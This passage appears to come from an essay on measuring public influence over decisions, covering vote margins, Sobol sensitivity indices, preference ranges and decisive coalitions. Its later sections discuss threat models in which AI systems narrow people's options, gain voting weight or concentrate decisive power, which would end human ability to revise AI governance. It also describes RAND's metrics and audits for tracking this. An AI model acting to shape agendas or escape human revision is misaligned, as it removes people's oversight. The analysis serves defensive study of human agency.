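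The margin is easy to calculate under majority rule but very hard to calculate under some other rules. The single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes and passes those ballots to the voters' next choices. A few changed ballots can alter the order of elimination and therefore the winner. Hillebrand and colleagues show that even roughly approximating this margin is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large election.

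The margin also depends on which changes count. In the quorum vote, the margin is 10 people if staying at home counts as a change, but if only switching sides counts, 185 supporters would have to switch to produce even a tie. The margin is also only the number of people needed to change the outcome at all, however small the change. In the tax example, if 101 of the people who want 30% came to want 30.1%, the rate would rise to 30.1% and the margin would be 101, the same as if they had wanted 35%.

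A researcher who wants to see more than the first change in the outcome can draw the full response curve, which gives the outcome for every size of preference change. For the party with five districts, the curve steps up just past gains of 0.5, 2.5 and 9 points, and steps down at losses of 4 and 8 points. The curve shows every flat stretch and jump without requiring the researcher to pick a step size. *Implementing Partisan Symmetry* states more generally that if votes move by the same amount in every district, the curve of seats against votes is an increasing step function.

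However, votes needn't move by the same amount everywhere. If the party gained five points in its safest district and none elsewhere, its average vote would rise by one point and it would win no extra seats. *The Essential Role of Statistical Inference in Evaluating Electoral Systems*, from the same debate about detecting unfair electoral maps, argues that any such estimate needs assumptions about how votes would swing. Estimating the far ends of the curve also requires knowing how a system would behave under preferences that nobody has ever observed, and the derivative was attractive mainly because it avoided that requirement.

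### When a derivative of zero is bad news

A flat derivative is arguably correct. If ten of A's 601 supporters change their minds, the outcome stays the same, and a government with 60% support knows that it can ignore them. Opinion usually moves a little at a time, so people will mostly experience the response to small changes.

This is a fair description of the ten people's position, but it doesn't follow that the 1,001 have no influence. The derivative would also be zero if military rulers were going to impose A whatever anybody wanted. Under majority rule, though, 101 people could end A by changing their minds, while under the military rulers all 1,001 could change theirs without affecting the outcome. Local sensitivity also implies that people lose influence by agreeing with one another, since it is largest at 501 supporters and zero when everyone supports A. It would be strange to conclude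 that a unanimous public has no say because no single member could have changed the result.

For majority votes, then, the flat derivative is mostly an artefact of the step size, and it depends more on how far support is from the jump than on the rule. But a flat derivative can also reflect a real lack of influence. Gelman and colleagues describe four voters with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, who decide by weighted majority. Any two of the first three can outvote the others, so the voter with 2 votes can never turn a losing side into a winning one and has no influence, whatever the others want.

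We can tell the two cases apart by enlarging the change until the outcome moves. If it never does, the unresponsiveness is real. The difficult cases are those where the outcome moves only after an enormous change. Suppose that replacing A with B took 95% of the votes. B has 400 supporters and would need 951, so 551 people would have to change sides. The margin is finite, so the public has some influence over A in principle. Whether it has any in practice depends on whether that many people could ever change sides, which neither the derivative nor the margin can show.

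## Large changes: variance-based sensitivity and Sobol indices

Local measures leave out which preferences are possible and how likely they are, so they can't be used to determine whether 551 people could ever change sides. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* that a derivative near zero can occur either at a minimum, where a larger change in either direction would raise the output, or at an inflection point, where a larger change would raise it in one direction and lower it in the other.

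Global sensitivity is the outcome's response over a whole range of possible preferences. A researcher states which preferences are possible and how probable each one is, then calculates how much the outcome varies across them. Engineers and scientists developed the standard methods for computer models with uncertain inputs, to find out which inputs they would have to measure better to make a prediction more certain. Most of the ways these methods can mislead about influence arise because they were designed for that purpose, not to determine who has influence.

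### Dividing up the variance

Suppose the public wants the government to spend either £10 million or £20 million on flood defences, with equal probability. The government spends what the public wants in a good year for the treasury and nothing in a bad year. Good and bad years are equally likely and independent of what the public wants. Spending is therefore £0 with probability one half, and £10 million or £20 million with probability one quarter each. In millions of pounds, the mean is 7.5 and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 68.75.

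Some of this variance comes from the public's preferences. Spending averages £5 million over good and bad years when the public wants £10 million, and £10 million when it wants £20 million. The variance of these two averages is 6.25. The treasury accounts for much more, since spending averages £15 million in good years and 0 in bad ones, which gives a variance of 56.25. The two variances add up to 62.5, and the remaining 6.25 is an interaction between the two inputs, which arises because the public's wishes affect spending only in good years.

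A Sobol index is the share of the outcome's variance that is attributable to one input. The first-order index counts only what the input does alone:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

Here Y is the outcome, Xᵢ is the input, and E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average outcome when Xᵢ has a given value and all the other inputs vary. For the public it is 6.25/68.75, or about 9%, and for the treasury about 82%. The total index adds every interaction that involves the input:

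Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except Xᵢ. To calculate it for the public, hold the treasury's situation fixed and let only the public's wishes vary. In a bad year the variance is 0 and in a good year it is 25, so the average is 12.5 and the index is about 18%. The same calculation for the treasury gives 91%.

The indices are named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', and Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli introduced the total index in 1996. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, describe the first-order index as the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if one could fix the input. Fixing the input at a particular value can raise the variance. If we learned that the public wanted £20 million, spending would be either 0 or 20, and its variance would rise to 100. They describe the total index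 as the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if one knew everything except that input.

When the inputs are independent, the shares of single inputs, pairs, triples and so on add up to 1. With k inputs there are 2ᵏ − 1 such shares, so a model with ten inputs has 1,023. Researchers therefore usually report just the first-order and total index of each input. If the two are equal, the input has no interactions. Total indices can add up to more than 1, as the 18% and 91% do here, because each interaction counts towards every input in it. If the inputs are dependent, as they would be if bad years also made people want less spending, the variance no longer splits cleanly into these shares. Researchers can then use Shapley values, which split joint effects among the inputs.

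The total index is closer to the meaning of influence than the first-order index is. Suppose a council is equally likely to have either of two leaders. On a yes-or-no question, one does what the public wants and the other does the opposite. Knowing what the public wants gives no clue to the decision, so the public's first-order index is 0. But under either leader the decision would reverse if the public changed its mind, so the public's total index is 1. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) accordingly uses first-order indices to rank inputs, but treats an input as non-influential only if its total index is close to zero.

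### Estimating the indices by sampling

Few models are simple enough to work through by hand, so researchers run them many times with randomly chosen inputs. To estimate a first-order index, they can plot the outcomes against the input, draw a smooth curve through the points and calculate the variance of the curve. They can use the same runs for every input. This method doesn't work for the total index, because nobody can sort the runs by all the other inputs at once.

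For the total index, Lo Piano and colleagues describe a method that uses two tables of random inputs, A and B, with N rows each. Each row is one imagined state of the world. The researcher copies every row of A but replaces a single entry, say the public's preferences, with the entry from the same row of B. The model then runs on both versions. The estimate of the total index's numerator is

(1/2N) Σ [f(aᵢ) − f(a′ᵢ)]²,

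where aᵢ is a row of A and a′ᵢ is the copy with new preferences. The formula halves the average because the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice the variance. In the flood example, new preferences differ from the old ones half the time and the year is good half the time, so a quarter of the pairs differ by £10 million. The average squared difference is 25, and half of that is 12.5, as before.

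Each pair in this calculation is a counterfactual preference change, with Z the same in both runs. Before normalisation, the total index is therefore half the average squared response to a random change of preferences. It also averages over Z, so it covers good years and bad ones. A group of inputs can share a single index, so even a large population's preferences can be treated as one input. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) lists the ability to treat inputs as a group among the desirable properties of a method.

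According to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), the standard design needs N(k + 2) runs for a full set of both indices, so ten inputs (k) and 1,000 rows (N) require 12,000 runs. Azzini, Mara and Rosati (2020), in *Monte Carlo estimators of first- and total-orders Sobol' indices*, found that a newer sampling strategy was more accurate than the usual one. Lo Piano and colleagues tested several designs for the total index on seven functions and concluded that existing best practice is hard to improve on.

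Another option is to fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, and calculate the indices from it. Francom and Nachtsheim tried this on a ten-input model of how strongly a metal resists deformation. An emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave about the same indices as a standard method that used two million runs. The standard method was unreliable with only 1,000.

Researchers cannot rerun a country's decisions 12,000 times, so they have to compute an index of human influence from a model of the outcome rule, and the index can be no more accurate than that model. If the model leaves out a lobby that quietly decides the matter, the public's estimated share of the variance will be large, however many runs the researchers use.

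### Three people voting

A majority vote among three people is a simple example that shows exactly what the indices measure. Suppose each person votes for or against a proposal with equal probability, independently of the others. A vote in favour is coded as +1 and a vote against as −1, and the outcome Y is +1 if the proposal passes and −1 if it fails. The proposal passes half the time, so Var(Y) is 1.

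If the first person votes in favour, the proposal fails only when both others vote against, which happens a quarter of the time. The average of Y is then ¾ − ¼ = ½. If the first person votes against, the average is −½. The variance of these two averages is ¼, so each person's first-order index is ¼.

The total index for the first person is the average variance that remains when the other two votes are held fixed. The other two agree half the time, and then the first person's vote changes nothing and the variance is 0. When they disagree, the first person's vote decides the outcome and the variance is 1. Each person's total index is therefore ½. This equals the chance of being decisive, because a person is decisive exactly when the other two disagree.

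The three first-order indices add up to only ¾. O'Donnell shows where the rest is by writing the rule as a formula:

Y = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

With fair, independent votes, each term's share of the variance is the square of its coefficient. Each person alone accounts for ¼, the interaction among all three accounts for ¼, and the pairwise interactions account for none. The first person's total index is ½, the sum of the two shares that involve them.

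A voter's total index equals the chance of being decisive when votes are fair and independent and the two outcomes are equally likely. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Voting Systems* (2023) explains that this chance is also the voter's Banzhaf power, a standard index in voting theory. With 1,001 people under majority rule, each person's first-order index is about 0.0006. The first-order indices add up to about 0.64, and the total indices add up to about 25, the average number of decisive voters.

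Neither sum measures the influence of the group. If the three voters are treated as one input, that input's first-order and total indices are both 1, because only their votes affect the result. The same is true of 1,001 voters or a million. A researcher who wants to know how much the whole public influences a decision should therefore treat the public as a single input rather than add up its members' indices.

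### How the assumed range changes the answer

Suppose a researcher studying the 1,001 voters assumes, based on past polls, that support for A is equally likely to be anywhere between 55% and 65%. A wins every time, so the outcome has no variance and the voters' index is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. If the researcher had assumed a range from 30% to 70%, A would win half the time and the index would be 1, even though the rule and the voters' actual preferences are the same in both cases.

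The range can also reverse a comparison between rules. If support lies between 60% and 70%, the index is undefined under majority rule but 1 under a two-thirds rule, because the measure meets the two-thirds threshold about a third of the time. If support lies between 45% and 55%, the index is 1 under majority rule and undefined under the two-thirds rule.

When the result is undefined, the researcher at least knows that something has gone wrong. That signal disappears once anything else can affect the outcome. Suppose a court strikes down the result of one vote in a hundred, at random, and imposes B. If support for A lies between 55% and 65%, A wins unless the court intervenes, so all the variance comes from the court. The court's index is 100% and the voters' total index is 0, so the voters count as non-influential. If support lies between 30% and 70%, the voters' total index is 99% and the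 court's is about 2%.

Saltelli and colleagues want a measure to depend on the range of each input and the shape of its distribution, which is right for their purposes. If engineers already know a temperature to within a tenth of a degree, it contributes little to the uncertainty in their prediction, however strongly the prediction depends on it. But people don't lose their influence over a law because their opinions are steady. A public that has supported pensions for fifty years, and would get them abolished if it turned against them, has a great deal of influence over pensions. Yet its share of the variance would be close to zero if the range came from its past opinions.

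Even in the sciences, the choice of range involves judgement. Hossain, Sidje and Mostafa (2025), in *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis*, compare local and global methods on models of chemical reactions in cells. In one model they vary one reaction rate from half to ten times its reference value, and another only from half to twice. The share of variance attributed to either rate depends on those limits. Francom and Nachtsheim mention recent work that repeats an analysis under several input distributions to see how much the results change.

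### Shares and absolute effects

The index can also change when the outcome keeps responding. Suppose a city sets its transport budget at the average amount residents want, plus or minus an adjustment its lenders demand. This average and the adjustment vary independently, each with a standard deviation of £5 million. The residents' share of the budget's variance is 25/(25 + 25), or 50%.

If the researcher assumes instead that residents' wishes have a standard deviation of £10 million, their variance is 100 and their share is 100/(100 + 25), or 80%. If the assumed standard deviation is £2.5 million, their share is 20%. In every case the budget rises by £1 million when residents want £1 million more, so the share changes only because the researcher assumes a different amount of variation in their wishes.

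The share also depends on how much the lenders' adjustment varies. If its standard deviation doubles to £10 million, the residents' share falls from 50% to 20%, although the budget still follows their wishes pound for pound. Their wishes now predict the budget less well, which may matter to them, but changing those wishes has the same effect as before. A fall in the share across a series of such studies would therefore not show that residents were losing influence over the budget.

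Someone with a stake in the answer could exploit this. A government that wanted to look responsive could assume that opinion varies widely, and its critics could assume that opinion hardly varies. Saltelli and colleagues describe a similar problem in policy models. The economist Edward Leamer had warned that honest accounting for uncertainty gives inconveniently wide results, which tempts modellers to adjust the uncertainty in their inputs. Saltelli and colleagues therefore want analysts to check whether anyone has inflated or deflated the assumed uncertainties. The same check makes sense for assumptions about what people might want.

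A Sobol index is a share of the outcome's variance, so it also leaves out how large that variance is. Suppose that in both Eastland and Westland, the tax rate the public wants is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Eastland's government moves the actual rate in proportion to the rate the public wants, but only between 29.9% and 30.1%. Nothing else affects the rate, so the public's index is 1. Westland's government adopts the rate the public wants, plus or minus an independent adjustment of equal variance that depends on foreign investors, so the public's index is ½. By the index, Eastland's public has twice as much influence as Westland's, even though its preferences can move the tax rate by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 40 in Westland.

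Reporting the absolute variance as well solves this problem, as does reporting its square root, the standard deviation, which is in the units of the outcome. The public's preferences give Eastland's tax rate a standard deviation of about 0.06 percentage points, compared with about 11.5 for Westland's. Francom and Nachtsheim present their results for the metal both as shares and as absolute variance. The variance of the metal's response shrinks as the metal deforms, so the same share represents less variation.

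For an individual voter the gap between share and effect can be enormous. If everyone supports A with probability p, and f is the probability that A wins, a voter's total index is

Tᵢ = Iᵢ × p(1 − p) / (f(1 − f)),

where Iᵢ is the chance of being decisive. The numerator has this form because the outcome varies with one person's vote only when that person is decisive, and then it varies exactly as the vote does. *Enhanced noise sensitivity, 2D directed polymers and Stochastic Heat Flow* (2025) proves that for yes-or-no outcomes this quantity is exactly half of another measure of influence, the average gap between the outcome and its mean over one input's possible values.

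At p = 0.6 and with 1,001 voters, each voter's chance of being decisive is about 3 in 100 billion. But B wins only about 8 times in 100 billion, so the outcome has almost no variance, and each voter's total index, which is a share of that variance, is about 10%. Someone who saw only the index might think that each of the 1,001 voters had substantial influence, even though A is practically certain to win.

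Absolute variance still depends on the range of preferences the researcher assumes. It is zero for the 1,001 voters when support lies between 55% and 65%, just as it would be if military rulers imposed A. It also grows when the researcher assumes more varied preferences, so it is hard to interpret unless the report states that assumption. For the transport budget, dividing the standard deviation due to residents by the standard deviation of their wishes gives the slope, which is 1 in all three versions. The division is less helpful under majority rule, where the effect of a wider range depends on whether that range includes the point at which the winner changes.

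### Other ways to measure a response over a range

Variance-based indices can take a lot of computation, and *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) notes that they can become impractical for large engineering problems. Morris screening, which the statistician Max Morris published in 1991, takes less. The researcher starts from a random setting of all the inputs, moves one input by a fixed step and divides the change in the outcome by the step to get an "elementary effect". This is repeated for each input from many starting points. The average size of an input's effects, ignoring plus and minus signs, indicates how much the input matters, and their spread indicates whether its effect varies with the starting point.

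Suppose the researcher imagines ten-point rises in support for A among the 1,001 voters, from starting points spread evenly between 30% and 60%. The rise changes the winner only when support starts between 40% and 50%, which is a third of the time. The average effect is positive and the spread is large, as one would expect from a rule with a jump. Testing k inputs from r starting points takes r(k + 1) runs. Francom and Nachtsheim used only 44 runs to test their ten inputs and identified the same three important ones as the Sobol indices did.

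Morris's method doesn't show whether a large spread comes from a jump, a curve or an interaction with another input. Lo Piano and colleagues prefer the total index, which uses very similar comparisons but rests on fewer assumptions and is easier to interpret. Barbedienne and colleagues recommend screening as a first step but caution that if it wrongly dismisses an input, every later analysis will leave that input out.

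A third approach averages derivatives over the whole range instead of taking one at a single point. The average squared derivative gives an upper limit on the total index and takes few runs to estimate. For the most important input to the metal model, the limit was 1.6, which is no help because an index can't exceed 1. The method did correctly show that two other inputs hardly mattered.

The derivative of a majority vote is zero almost everywhere, so the average is zero too, even when the voters' total index is 1. The upper limit holds only for outcomes that change smoothly. Replacing the votes with probabilities would smooth the outcome, but with many voters a small random sample might miss the narrow band where the derivative is large.

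Distribution-based measures, also called moment-independent measures, do not rely on variance. One of them, the delta index, is the total variation distance between the distribution of outcomes and their distribution when one input is fixed, averaged over that input's possible values. In the three-person vote, the proposal passes with probability ½. This rises to ¾ if the first person votes in favour and falls to ¼ if they vote against. The distance is ¼ in both cases, so the delta index is ¼.

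Stretching or compressing the scale of the outcome can change the Sobol indices substantially but leaves the delta index unchanged. This happens, for example, when a researcher analyses the logarithm of spending instead of spending itself. The choice of index can matter in practice, because the second most important input to Francom and Nachtsheim's metal model was different under the delta index than under the Sobol indices.

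But the delta index doesn't depend on scale, which is a weakness here. Eastland's tax rate would have the same delta index if it moved forty points in response to the public instead of a fifth of a point. The delta index is also 0 for the public whose council has either an obedient or a spiteful leader, because the decision is equally likely to go either way whatever the public wants. In that case, the total index fully captures the public's influence.

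### Changing one input at a time

The simplest way to study a range is to move each input in turn to its highest and lowest values while keeping the others at their actual values. Saltelli and Annoni criticised this practice in 2010, and Saltelli and colleagues later found that many published sensitivity analyses still fail to explore their inputs properly, though the extent varies by discipline.

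If each input is one dimension of a cube and the analysis starts at the centre, changing one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the tested points lie inside a sphere that just touches the faces. With three inputs, the sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten it fills only 0.25% of the corresponding ten-dimensional shape, so the other 99.75% of the combinations go untested.

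The untested combinations may be the ones in which people have influence. Suppose all three voters support a proposal. If any one of them changes sides, it still passes. A researcher who changed one vote at a time would conclude that nobody's vote matters, though any two voters could defeat the proposal together. In the flood example, a researcher who started from a bad year would find that changing the public's wishes had no effect on spending, and one who started from a good year would find that spending followed those wishes exactly.

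Changing one input at a time is appealing partly because the result is easy to interpret, since only that input can have caused the change in the outcome. The total index keeps this advantage because each pair of runs differs in a single input. But the other inputs take new values from one pair to the next, so the result doesn't depend on a single starting point. Changing the voters together as one input covers the cases where no single voter matters.

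The table applies these measures to the 1,001 voters, 601 of whom support A. The outcome is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. For the global measures, support for A is equally likely to be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and nothing else affects the result. In the third column, k is the number of inputs, r the number of starting points and N the number of rows in each random table.

| Measure | What it compares | Model runs | Result for the 1,001 voters |
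|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative (local) | Outcomes just beside the actual preferences | k + 1 | 0 |
| One input at a time (from one starting point) | The actual outcome and outcomes at each input's extremes | A few per input | B wins at 30%, A wins at 70% |
| Morris screening (global) | Outcomes before and after a fixed step, from many random starting points | r(k + 1) | A ten-point rise changes the winner from a third of starting points |
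| Averaged squared derivative (global) | Outcomes just beside many random points | Often a few hundred | 0 |
| First-order Sobol index (global) | Average outcomes at different values of one input | N(k + 2), with total indices | 1, with a variance of 0.25 |
| Total Sobol index (global) | Outcomes when only one input changes, across many settings of the others | N(k + 2), with first-order indices | 1, with a variance of 0.25 |
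| Delta index (global) | The distribution of outcomes with and without one input fixed | Many, or an emulator | 0.5, the most possible for a yes-or-no outcome |

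## Which alternative preferences should count: realistic ones or all conceivable ones

The Sobol index of the 1,001 voters went from 1 to undefined when the researcher assumed a narrower range of support for A. Choosing a range determines which preferences are in the perturbation set, and a researcher has to make that choice before assigning them probabilities. A realistic set contains only preferences that people have held or could plausibly come to hold, while an arbitrary set contains every preference anyone can describe, however unlikely.

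### What counts as "not too distant"

Lewis's account leans towards realistic sets, because it requires only that the effect vary across a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of the cause. *Causation as Influence* counts several patterns of dependence as influence. The effect may change with every alteration. It may change only with large alterations, as the voters' policy does when 601 of them support A. Or it may change only with small ones, as when a government adjusts a tax to suit opinion but would never abolish it. But a researcher who considers only nearby preferences will never find the point at which that government stops responding.

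Schaffer (2001), in *Causation, influence, and effluence*, isn't much troubled that Lewis left the range and the distance vague, since he thinks causation is itself vague. The vagueness matters more to someone who has to compare two governments, because the choice of range and distance can change which government the comparison favours.

Schaffer's main objection to Lewis's definition uses a case in which Vic is strapped to a chair and covered in electrodes. Pam has a single button in one room, and Bob has a vast switchboard in another. Pam presses her button, Bob merely watches, and Vic gets a shock. Pam plainly caused it, but Bob could have used the switchboard to change the shock in any number of ways, so on Lewis's definition he has far more influence over it than she does. Lewis could say that using the switchboard is too distant an alteration of watching to count, but Schaffer calls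 that ad hoc.

Noordhof (2001), in *In defence of influence?*, disagrees. He says that watching with one eye or through binoculars is an alteration of watching, but operating a switchboard isn't. However, he also gives a harder version of the story, and doubts that any measure of similarity between alterations would classify it correctly without treating slight differences in timing as too distant. He suspects that Lewis might use his own judgements about what causes what to decide which alterations count. A measure of influence can't work that way, because researchers who admit only the alternatives that confirm what they already believe about a government will learn nothing from the result.

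Lewis's treatment of Bob seems defensible as a verdict on influence. Bob didn't cause the shock, but persuading him would be a good way to get Vic a different one. Varying what Bob wants instead of what he does also avoids having to decide whether pressing switches is a kind of watching. The remaining difficulty is deciding how far Bob's wants may vary.

### The case for realistic preferences

The argument for realistic sets is that researchers should be able to check a measure against data. If support for a policy has ranged from 45% to 65% over thirty years, they can compare what the government did at 48% with what it did at 62%, but they have no data on what it would do at 3%. This reasoning is sound, but past data only show which preferences people have held, and people can come to hold others. A set built from American polls in 1990 would have left out majority support for same-sex marriage.

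The next premise is that a measure should concern changes that could happen. Suppose replacing A takes 95% of the votes, and no plausible shift in opinion would ever make the necessary 551 people change sides. The public's influence over A is then of no practical use to the public, and a measure that counts only realistic preferences will show this. The premise's weak point is that "could happen" has no settled meaning, since more can happen in fifty years than in one and people disagree about which causes to allow. One proposal counts any preferences that a biologically normal intervention could produce.

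The last premise is that researchers shouldn't assume the outcome rule works the same way under preferences they have never observed. Northland's government raised spending on flood defences by 10% when support rose from 50% to 60%. On a straight line through those figures, spending would halve if support fell from 50% to zero. The government might do that, abolish the programme, or keep most of it to protect the ports. Lewis similarly says that, over long intervals of history, claims about what would have happened become so speculative that we can know little about what depended on what.

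This premise is strongest when researchers have to estimate the rule from past behaviour. It matters much less when the rule is written down and followed, because researchers then know without extrapolating that 1,001 votes for B would defeat A.

Influence is hard to measure outside the realistic set, but that difficulty isn't evidence for or against people having influence there. If the realistic set covers support between 45% and 65%, a study can conclude that policy follows opinion within that range. Readers are likely to remember the result as "policy follows opinion", a broader claim that the study can't support.

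### The case for arbitrary preferences

Two canteens have identical diners who have never wanted anything but soup. The cook in the first makes whichever of two soups they ask for but would refuse to make anything else, while the cook in the second would make any dish they asked for. If only realistic alternative preferences count, the diners have the same measured influence in both canteens, because both cooks would make anything the diners might realistically want. But the diners in the second canteen already have more say over their lunch, even though none of them has asked for another dish.

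The main premise of the argument for arbitrary sets is that how much influence people have shouldn't depend on whether they happen to want what the system already supplies. A second premise is that an unusual wish may matter most. People seldom want to dismiss their government or call off a war, so on most days a realistic set would leave such wishes out. But much of the value of being able to do these things lies in the few occasions when people want to.

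Ingham (2013) gives a related reason in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*. Some patterns of preference make the will of the majority hard to define, and many political theorists dismiss them as rare. Ingham thinks it is worth asking whether ideas such as popular control can be defined so that they hold whether or not those patterns occur. A definition that works only while people have convenient preferences would be of little help if those preferences changed.

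If a measure of influence counts all conceivable preferences, it will include some that no society can satisfy. People may want lower taxes, higher spending and no borrowing, and if failing to get all three counted against their influence, every public would appear powerless. Ingham's taxi example shows a way to avoid this. A passenger determines where the taxi goes if the driver would go to any feasible destination "within limits" that the passenger wanted. The driver's inability to reach the Moon doesn't reduce the passenger's control. The limits depend on what the taxi can do, not on how likely the passenger is to want a given destination. A researcher can likewise leave out impossible outcomes and still include very unlikely preferences for possible ones.

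### A system that serves only present wishes

Suppose a system sets a country's tax rate at 30% because people want 30%, but would keep it there whatever they wanted. Lewis discusses a similar case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way. She can read his brain and would take control of it if she saw that he was going to do something else. Jones does what she wants unprompted, so she leaves him alone. Lewis concludes that the initial state of Jones's brain causes his behaviour but doesn't influence it, because every other initial state would have led to the same behaviour.

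A realistic set of alternative preferences exposes this system as long as it includes any rate other than 30%. It does not expose a system that grants any rate from 25% to 35% but none outside that range. If the average rate people want has always stayed between 28% and 32%, the tax will appear to follow their preferences exactly.

People who will never want a 50% tax rate may lose nothing by being unable to get one. That reasoning is much less convincing for the wish to replace the system itself, because people may not want to replace it until it starts to harm them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats human agency as people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. In its account, the existential danger arises when people permanently lose the means to revise those arrangements, not whenever AI takes over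 a task that people used to do. On this view, a perturbation set should always include a profile in which people want to change or remove the system, even if hardly anyone wants that now.

The philosopher Philip Pettit reaches a similar conclusion from his account of freedom. According to *The Limits of Popular Control over Government*, Pettit thinks people are free when nobody dominates them. He defines domination as subjection to interference they don't control, so even a kind ruler can dominate people. Pettit believes that popular control can keep a government from dominating its citizens, but the paper argues that it can't.

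### A constitution that blocks persecution

Suppose that 50 of the 1,001 people belong to a religious minority, and a court will strike down any law that persecutes them, even if the other 951 want it. If all conceivable preferences count, the court reduces the public's influence. If only realistic preferences count, the same constitutional clause reduces the public's influence in a country where many people want to persecute the minority, but not in one where nobody does.

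Excluding a preference for persecution from the set because persecution is wrong would build the researcher's moral views into the measure, and another researcher could exclude a preference for high taxes on the same principle. It seems better to accept that the court reduces the majority's influence and to add that the reduction is good, because a society shouldn't want people to have unlimited influence over others' lives.

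*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) also treats weak support and harm to a minority as separate reasons for a society to withhold consent from an option. To protect minorities, it adapts a voting concept called the proportional veto core, based on the idea that a group should be able to block a share of the options roughly in proportion to its size. A policy can therefore have wide support and still not receive consent.

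Whether the constitution gives the minority any influence depends on how it is written. If the court would strike down the law even when the 50 didn't object to it, they are safe, but their preferences don't affect the outcome. They do have influence if they can waive the protection. The majority may also have more influence than it seems. If two thirds of the voters can amend the constitution, 668 people can remove the protection, and a researcher who considers only ordinary legislation will miss this.

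### People whose imaginable wishes have narrowed

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes how AI could reduce human agency by shaping which options people see, without casting a vote. People wouldn't know about the excluded options, so they would have no reason to miss them.

A city could spend its transport budget on roads, buses, trams, ferries or cycle lanes, but its planning system will only ever build roads or run buses. In the first year some residents want trams and don't get them, so the public's influence looks partial. Twenty years later nobody thinks about trams. A realistic set of alternative preferences now includes only roads and buses, and the city provides whichever of the two residents prefer. Measured influence has risen to its maximum, although the system still offers only those two options. Philosophers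 use the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that have shrunk to fit what is available.

I think this is the most damaging objection to drawing a realistic set from current opinion, because the score improves as the problem gets worse. An arbitrary set avoids it only in part, since researchers live in the same city and can list only the options they can think of. It would help to fix the list in advance and include what people wanted before the system arrived, what people in other cities want, and what any small group wants now. Trams would stay on that list. The list would be wide but still realistic, because somebody has held every preference on it.

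### Decisive coalitions

One way of measuring influence needs no judgement about which preferences are realistic. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, a coalition is decisive for A over B if the group chooses A over B in every profile (combination of members' preferences) in which the whole coalition prefers A, whatever everyone else wants. A profile that has never occurred therefore counts as much as today's. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), which studies how to combine several people's beliefs, also defines decisive coalitions by a condition on every profile, and calls a decisive coalition of one person a dictator.

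The RAND model of Moon and Boudreaux uses these coalitions to track human agency with three metrics. The distribution of decisive coalitions describes which groups can settle choices. Minimal coalition size is the number of members in a decisive coalition that would stop being decisive if it lost any member. The composition of minimal coalitions is the number of humans and the number of AI systems in them.

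The table applies the last two metrics to five ways of choosing between A and B. The first three are simple majority votes.

| Who decides | Minimal coalition size | Humans in a minimal coalition | Can humans alone settle the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 humans | 501 | 501 | Yes |
| 1,001 humans and 500 AI systems | 751 | 251 to 751 | Yes |
| 1,001 humans and 1,002 AI systems | 1,002 | 0 to 1,001 | No |
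| One human official | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1,001 humans who must all agree | 1,001 | 1,001 | Yes |

Adding AI voters is an example of what Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement. Replacing the vote with one official is an extreme form of human disenfranchisement. Their third pathway is agenda control, the shaping of options that Boudreaux described in the interview.

They also identify a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A theorem by François Maniquet and Philippe Mongin, restated in *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026), shows how a rule can concentrate power this much. It concerns groups that sort objects into categories, judge each object separately and follow their members whenever they are unanimous. The decisive coalitions then form an ultrafilter, which means that any two of them overlap in a group that is itself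 decisive, and that if everyone is divided into two camps, exactly one camp is decisive. In a finite group, the overlap of all the decisive coalitions is therefore decisive too. It can't contain two people, because putting them in opposite camps would produce a smaller decisive group, so it contains one person, who decides everything. Majority voting between two options avoids this, since two majorities of 501 among 1,001 voters may share just one member, who can't settle the vote alone.

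Counting every conceivable preference profile avoids guesses about what people might want, but it causes other problems. Under the bare definition, a citizen is decisive for A if A wins in every profile in which she prefers it. If military rulers impose A whatever anybody wants, each citizen therefore counts as decisive for A. The mistake becomes visible only when one checks B, for which even a unanimous public is not decisive. The same check identifies the system that would hold taxes at 30% against all opposition.

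The definition also leaves out influence that comes in degrees. In the earlier example, a court strikes down the result of one vote in a hundred at random and imposes B. No coalition of voters can then guarantee A, so by this definition voters who get their way 99 times in 100 are no more decisive for A than people who never do.

A larger minimal coalition does not mean more influence either. The rule that all 1,001 people must agree has the largest human coalition in the table, yet it lets one person stop the other 1,000. If the threshold for change falls from 951 people to 501, the minimal coalition shrinks and the public can act more easily. Taken literally, the terminal state would even include a club that acts only when all its members agree, because the whole club is then the single minimal coalition. Readers can infer little about who has lost influence from a coalition size such as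 1,002 or 501 without the other two metrics.

The metrics don't measure whether a coalition could ever form, and this practical worry favours realistic sets. They also count a human who approves whatever an AI system recommends as a full member of the coalition. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how wide an AI system's authority is. In June 2026 he and his colleagues were still developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making. Override rates would help identify people who approve everything, but they depend on what people currently want, so a low rate may only mean that the recommendations suit them.

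### Popular control

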